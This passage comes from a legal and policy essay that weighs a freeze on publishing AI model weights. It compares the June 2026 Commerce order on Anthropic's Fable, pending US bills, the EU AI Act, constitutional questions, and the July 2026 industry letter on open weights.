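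Commerce could close access within hours because the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic could switch off. Reddie notes that access to the models' abilities crossed borders while the weights remained in the United States. Nobody had to find copies of the weights, and Anthropic could turn the models back on once the government reversed its decision.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June instead, even hobbyists with a home connection could have downloaded a file the size of Kimi K3 before Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday. The letter would have required Anthropic to take down its own copy. Commerce could then have written to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, making the model harder to find and rent. But people who had already downloaded it could have kept running it, and some would probably have shared it, as people did with LLaMA.

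Officials issued the order because they worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards with a clever prompt. That reason would also have made little sense if users had held the weights, because they could have removed the safeguards themselves.

Even though Fable was a hosted model, the order could not recover the answers people had collected during about three days of public use. If Anthropic is right about how quickly MiniMax once turned to a new Claude model, three days is enough time for a rival to gather useful material for distillation.

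The order also affected many people who posed no danger. Anthropic said Fable had hundreds of millions of users. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. Unlike the 1986 law, the June order took a product away from existing users, including Americans it did not apply to, and left Anthropic free to keep training successor models.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ mainly in how much a developer would have to do before release.

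Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does informally. For open weights, the most useful part is the timing of the approval. If release includes publishing the weights, as it does in ordinary usage, the regulator would decide while the developer still had the only copies. That is a considerable improvement on the 2025 export rule, which stopped applying once weights were published and could no longer be controlled.

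Requiring a licence to release a model differs from a freeze because the licensing office approves any model that passes its tests, so the number of lawful models could grow every month. Approval before release also cannot undo earlier releases.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and the draft about two weeks later. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The government could also limit how fast models' capabilities grow. This power comes closer to the purpose of a freeze than anything in the other two bills because it would apply to models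 that do not yet exist, though a freeze would allow no growth at all.

Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. A developer who expected trouble from the new regulator could publish its weights in that time, whereas gun makers had 39 days' notice of the 1986 ban. Lambert's list of key open-weight releases has 18 entries in three and a half years. At that rate, developers would publish seven or eight more before the rules began, even if none of them rushed.

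Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the oldest of the three bills. Restrepo (2026) wrote in July, in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Trahan has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have less to do in advance, so the bill's effect on open weights would depend heavily on how quickly the regulator used its power to block a model.

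Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also working on a separate bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike the other three bills, this draft would override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had not published any text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

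### Grandfathering that expires in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a cut-off date. Its duties for general-purpose models, which include documenting the model, respecting copyright and publishing a summary of the training data, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, so OpenAI had to meet the duties from the start. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, so Moonshot has until the 2027 deadline.

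American owners of registered machine guns never have to bring them into line with the rules for new ones, whereas European rules only give developers of older AI models more time to comply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, those developers don't have to retrain their models to correct something done in the past if that is impossible, but they have to disclose and justify the gap. The Act comes closer to a permanent exemption for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Systems on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply fall under them only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities eventually have to comply anyway.

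The Commission has also had to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, a problem for any freeze that lets people keep using old models. Under its guidelines, further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life. For anyone else, the suggested threshold is one third of the computing used to train the original. A company that gave Llama 2 as much extra training as Llemma received, 37.5 per cent of the original amount, would just cross it and take on a developer's duties. An outsider can't tell from the weights alone whether a model has crossed the threshold. The original developer could perhaps also improve an old model greatly and still keep its extra time.

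The EU AI Act does not close access to models. A developer can publish a new model in Europe if it meets its duties under the Act, and many open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer could withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable, but with an open-weight model it could do little more than take down its own download page.

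The table compares these measures with the 1986 law. The EU's rule looks most like that law because it treats models differently by date, but it allows new models, and its special treatment of older ones expires.

| Measure | What it restricts | Dates | What already exists | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 machine gun law | New machine guns in private hands | Since 19 May 1986 | Lawful guns stay lawful | Freeze |
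| US export rule on weights | Exports of the strongest closed weights | January 2025; never enforced; rescinded 19 November 2026 | Published weights exempt | Licensing |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreigners' use of two hosted models | 12 to 30 June 2026 | All customers cut off at first | Temporary suspension |
| US rule on remote computing | Chips that serve companies from China and some other countries | Since 19 November 2026 | Existing services have 90 days to get a licence | Licensing |
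| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Not law | Approval cannot undo an earlier release | Licensing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Dangerous models and the growth of capabilities | Not law; most measures start after 18 months | Copies stay in circulation | Oversight with a power to block |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models | Not law | Copies stay in circulation | Oversight with a power to block |
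| EU AI Act | Models whose developers do not meet their duties | Since 2 August 2025 | Older models have until 2 August 2027 | Regulation with temporary grandfathering |

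## Would a freeze on weights be lawful in the United States, and who would gain?

A federal law that barred developers from publishing dangerous new weights would probably be constitutional. A freeze on every model published after a certain date, including harmless ones, would be much harder to defend. Existing export law gives the government no clear power to impose either rule. Companies that already run strong closed models would gain the most, because new free models could no longer compete with them.

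### Are weights speech?

Gun owners have challenged the 1986 ban under the Second Amendment. A developer who wanted to publish weights would rely on the First Amendment's protection of speech. No court seems to have decided whether weights count as speech, so lawyers argue from older cases about computer code.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He needed an export licence to publish it, but the State Department refused to license either the program or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, which ended without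 a new ruling.

Other appeals courts adopted the reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code for unlocking DVDs was speech. But it upheld an order against distributing the code, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

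*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, argues that these cases don't protect weights. A programmer can read a short script and see how it works, but even an expert learns nothing from reading billions of numbers. People use weights mainly to make a computer run the model. Weights therefore resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, more than source code. Rozenshtein also rejects the reply that weights are expressive because people can learn about AI from them. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though taking it apart is the best way to learn how it works.

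The code cases leave some room to argue that weights are protected speech. The Bernstein panel refused to let the government regulate source code freely just because the code also makes a computer do something, and it expressly left object code undecided. The trial judge had gone further and treated object code as a protected language. Weights also convey something to people, since researchers use software to study them and learn how a model works. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of what they are made of and how developers make them. If a court agreed, the government would have to show a compelling reason for its rule and tailor the rule narrowly to that reason.

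Rozenshtein is more convincing about the file itself. But a music file, like a file of model weights, can't be read by eye, and the government still can't ban one because it dislikes the song. Rozenshtein answers that a video game's code may not be speech, but a ban on selling the game would violate the rights of people who want to play it. The better First Amendment objection to a freeze may therefore come from a model's users rather than its publisher.

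### Permission before publication

Mark and Scher also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They add that if a court held that the weights are protected too, a law requiring developers to get approval before release would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens.

Courts are especially hostile to some prior restraints. If the government classified AI research as secret, Mark and Scher think it would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to be more lenient about required approval for model releases or hosted access, because an approval procedure can include safeguards for the applicant. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it said that a state film board had to decide quickly and that, to ban a film, it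 had to go to court promptly and prove its case.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. Deadlines, published standards and quick appeals would burden the government little, and they could help the scheme survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. They would also have improved the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce does not publish letters of that kind, so other companies have to guess about the threat. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models.

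Good procedure would not save a true freeze, though, because no application could succeed. The government would have to defend the ban itself.

### Publishing, possessing and hosting

A ban on publishing weights would be the easiest to defend, as long as people could still use the models through a host. Researchers could still publish papers and source code. Rozenshtein notes that most people who use AI models use closed ones or get access through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. If someone posted weights to protest regulation, the First Amendment would apply. The government could still win by showing that it had an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and that it restricted no more speech than necessary.

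A fixed cut-off date would do badly on that last point, because the government would struggle to explain why it needed to bar harmless new models. A ban only on models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities would be much narrower.

A ban on possession would reach people who already have the weights at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone for privately possessing obscene films, even though it could ban their sale. That case doesn't help people who own weights if weights are only a tool. But some people do constitutionally protected work with a model on their own machine. A journalist, for example, might use one to search leaked documents that can't safely be sent to a host. Grandfathering would reduce the constitutional conflict by letting people keep older models, and so would limiting the ban to models with proven dangerous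 abilities.

Hosting raises the hardest speech questions because it involves text that people read and write. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, but doesn't give the model itself rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on a right to information, which would belong to users. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues instead that a model's answers are not well understood as messages from one human to another, though it accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

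The reason for a hosting ban would therefore matter greatly. A court could accept a rule against hosting a model that breaks into computer networks, because the rule concerns what the model can do. It would almost certainly strike down a rule that banned hosting a model because of its political answers. If Congress banned both publishing and hosting, users would have no lawful way to access a new model, which would strengthen their case against both bans.

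### Is using a model remotely an export?

Even if a freeze is constitutional, it needs a statute that authorizes it. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Export law provides little authority, as the June order showed.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might want to control: the weights, the answers and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on a hosted model's weights would apply mainly to the company's own foreign employees, and not to ordinary users. Those employees may include people needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

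A model's answers might sometimes count as exports too. The export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a cyberweapon could meet that definition, but ordinary answers such as recipes could not. To justify cutting off every foreigner from every answer, Commerce would have to argue that the company's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous ones.

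Access is the most doubtful category. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner access inside the United States is an export only if it "releases" technology or source code. In 2016 Commerce wrote that the ability to access a technology is not itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user does not see the weights or the source code. The regulation Commerce cited was also an odd choice, because it concerns military intelligence uses in certain countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

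Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to recovering source code from object code, which is difficult but possible, yet the regulations exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country. Distillation is the more serious threat in practice, judging by the millions of exchanges that Anthropic says its rivals collected. But a distilled model has its own weights, so it is still hard to argue that the original developer released anything except answers.

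In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), which would let the government control remote access as well as exports. Members apparently thought that existing law didn't cover remote access. A vote in one chamber can't settle what the older law means, but it makes Commerce's broad reading harder to defend. A customer of Anthropic challenged that reading in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, and no court seems to have decided the question.

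Commerce's November rule on remote computing controls the chips that large data centres use to serve companies from China and certain other countries. Chips are physical goods, so Commerce can control them without first proving that a remote user receives an export. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later, even if its current operator had no part in the original export.

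The export regulations would not support a domestic freeze. An American who keeps weights in the United States and does not show them to foreigners is not exporting them. The regulations also generally exempt published software. Congress would have to pass a new law to stop Americans from publishing or possessing weights.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If Congress outlawed existing weights, developers and users would probably claim that it had taken their property. The success of those claims would depend on what the law required them to do.

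Owners would have the strongest claim to compensation if the government took the weights for its own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. An order to delete a file is different because the government gains nothing from it. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim by owners of bump stocks, devices that help a semi-automatic rifle fire rapidly. Maryland had banned the devices without paying for them, but it had not taken them for itself or given them to anyone else.

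Owners can sometimes also win compensation when a rule lets them keep their property but destroys its value. Courts consider how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of rule it was. Owners of movable property have a weaker claim than landowners. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling old objects made with eagle feathers, partly because owners could still keep, display or give away the objects.

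A developer that could no longer publish its weights but could still sell hosted access would be in a similar position, and would probably get no compensation. If the law also banned hosting, a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars might become worthless. The developer would then have a serious claim, though the government would answer that nobody has a right to be paid for giving up a dangerous activity.

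People who downloaded open weights would struggle to show a large loss, because compensation normally depends on market value, and a file that anyone can download for free has a market value close to zero. A hospital that had spent a million dollars fine-tuning the file could claim more.

Grandfathering avoids most of these claims because nobody loses a lawful copy. The 1986 law even made registered machine guns more valuable. A developer whose model was still in training on the cut-off date might complain about wasted spending, but it would have no published model to lose. If officials later removed a dangerous model from the list, however, the question of compensation would arise again.

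A registry could cause a separate problem if officials disclosed what developers filed. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential. A filing that gave the order of a model's training text might reveal something useful to a rival, though a hash would not.

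### What a closed stock is worth

A registered M16 is expensive because no newcomer can lawfully obtain a new one. A copy of a grandfathered open-weight model would have no such scarcity value if anyone could still copy it. Permission to offer a better model would be valuable instead.

Suppose a company charges $15 per million tokens for a closed model, and a customer could run an open one for $5. The customer will choose the closed model only if it is worth at least $10 more per million tokens. Today, new open models keep the difference in value small. If a freeze stopped them while closed models kept improving, the difference would grow each year, and the company could charge more. Competition from other closed models would still limit its price, so its gain would depend on how many closed developers there were and how hard they competed.

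Cloud companies on an approved list of hosts would gain in the same way. Startups that build on open weights would lose, since they would have to use ageing models or buy access from companies that might compete with them. Chip makers could lose too, because every organisation that runs its own model is a possible customer for their chips.

### The open letter of July 2026

These interests came into the open in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. American officials were already discussing restrictions on Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese developers of open-weight models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on a list that would in effect have barred American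 companies from using their models without a licence.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter promoted by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The letter conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, which it said would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. It also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted targeted action against unlawful copying.

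None of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX.

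OpenAI's signature was a surprise. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two labs as united against researchers, startups and other supporters of open models. Fortune (2026) asked whether the big companies' support was genuine. They certainly gave up little by signing, because the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model.

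Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it came out, Dario Amodei said Anthropic opposed a ban on open weights but disagreed with parts of the letter. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, a danger that does not depend on whether the weights are public. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not prevent misuse either, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

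Amodei's argument about attackers works well against a ban on using weights, but it doesn't apply to a ban on publishing them, which would take effect before attackers could get a copy. A freeze on publishing American weights could therefore prevent some misuse, at least until a foreign developer released an equally good model.

Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed models from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Anthropic would benefit from the measures it proposed, because chip controls would hold back its Chinese rivals and action on distillation would make its models harder to copy. Nvidia also had an interest, since it makes the chips that Amodei wanted to keep out of China. Neither company's interests show that its arguments are wrong. Mishcon de Reya, a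 law firm, found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

### Power, foreign models and research

The letter's strongest argument was about concentrated power. If a few closed models ran much of the economy, a security breach or hidden fault at one company could affect everyone who relied on it. The June order had just shown that a government could also switch off such a model within hours. People who put misuse first see this as an advantage, and they can rightly add that a few secure companies are easier to inspect than thousands of hosts. But those companies would also decide who could use the best AI and at what price, and a freeze would let them keep that power without having to outdo new open rivals.

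An American freeze could also increase dependence on China. Because the strongest open-weight model is already Chinese, companies that wanted to run a current model on their own machines would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one. If Congress barred those models too, American companies would have to rely on domestic hosted services, while companies abroad could keep using the Chinese models. Amodei replied that a secret model built for the Chinese military would be more dangerous than a published one. Even if that is true, a foreign hospital would still have to choose between a Chinese model it can keep and an American service it could lose in an evening.

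Freezing weights would hurt some kinds of research more than others. The signatories included EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models for research, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Under a freeze, such groups could still examine grandfathered models, but what they learned might not apply to newer ones. Developers could give vetted researchers access to new weights, but they might turn away those most likely to embarrass them. An independent body could choose the researchers instead.

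The letter also argued that open models help defenders find and fix flaws. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where defences take far longer to prepare than an attack. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions. Testing is a better basis for policy than assuming that openness always helps or always harms, but tests of a single model can't show whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from it.

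### A safe harbour for weaker models

Amodei also mentioned industry proposals to require testing only for the most capable models and to exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. The exemption would act as a safe harbour for open weights, allowing developers to publish any model below the capability limit without asking permission.

The safe harbour would make a law easier to defend under the First Amendment because the law would restrict fewer harmless models. It would also keep much of the market open to newcomers. Congress would have to decide whether the safe harbour still protected a developer after someone else had fine-tuned its model for an attack. Few developers would publish weights if they were liable for every altered copy, but they would have less reason to filter dangerous material out of the training text if they were never liable. Congress could limit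 protection to developers who had taken specified precautions before release.

AI companies would have a commercial stake in where the limit is set. A low limit would let startups and universities publish only models too weak to compete with the leading closed ones. Raising it enough to let them compete would also exempt some of the models most useful to an attacker.
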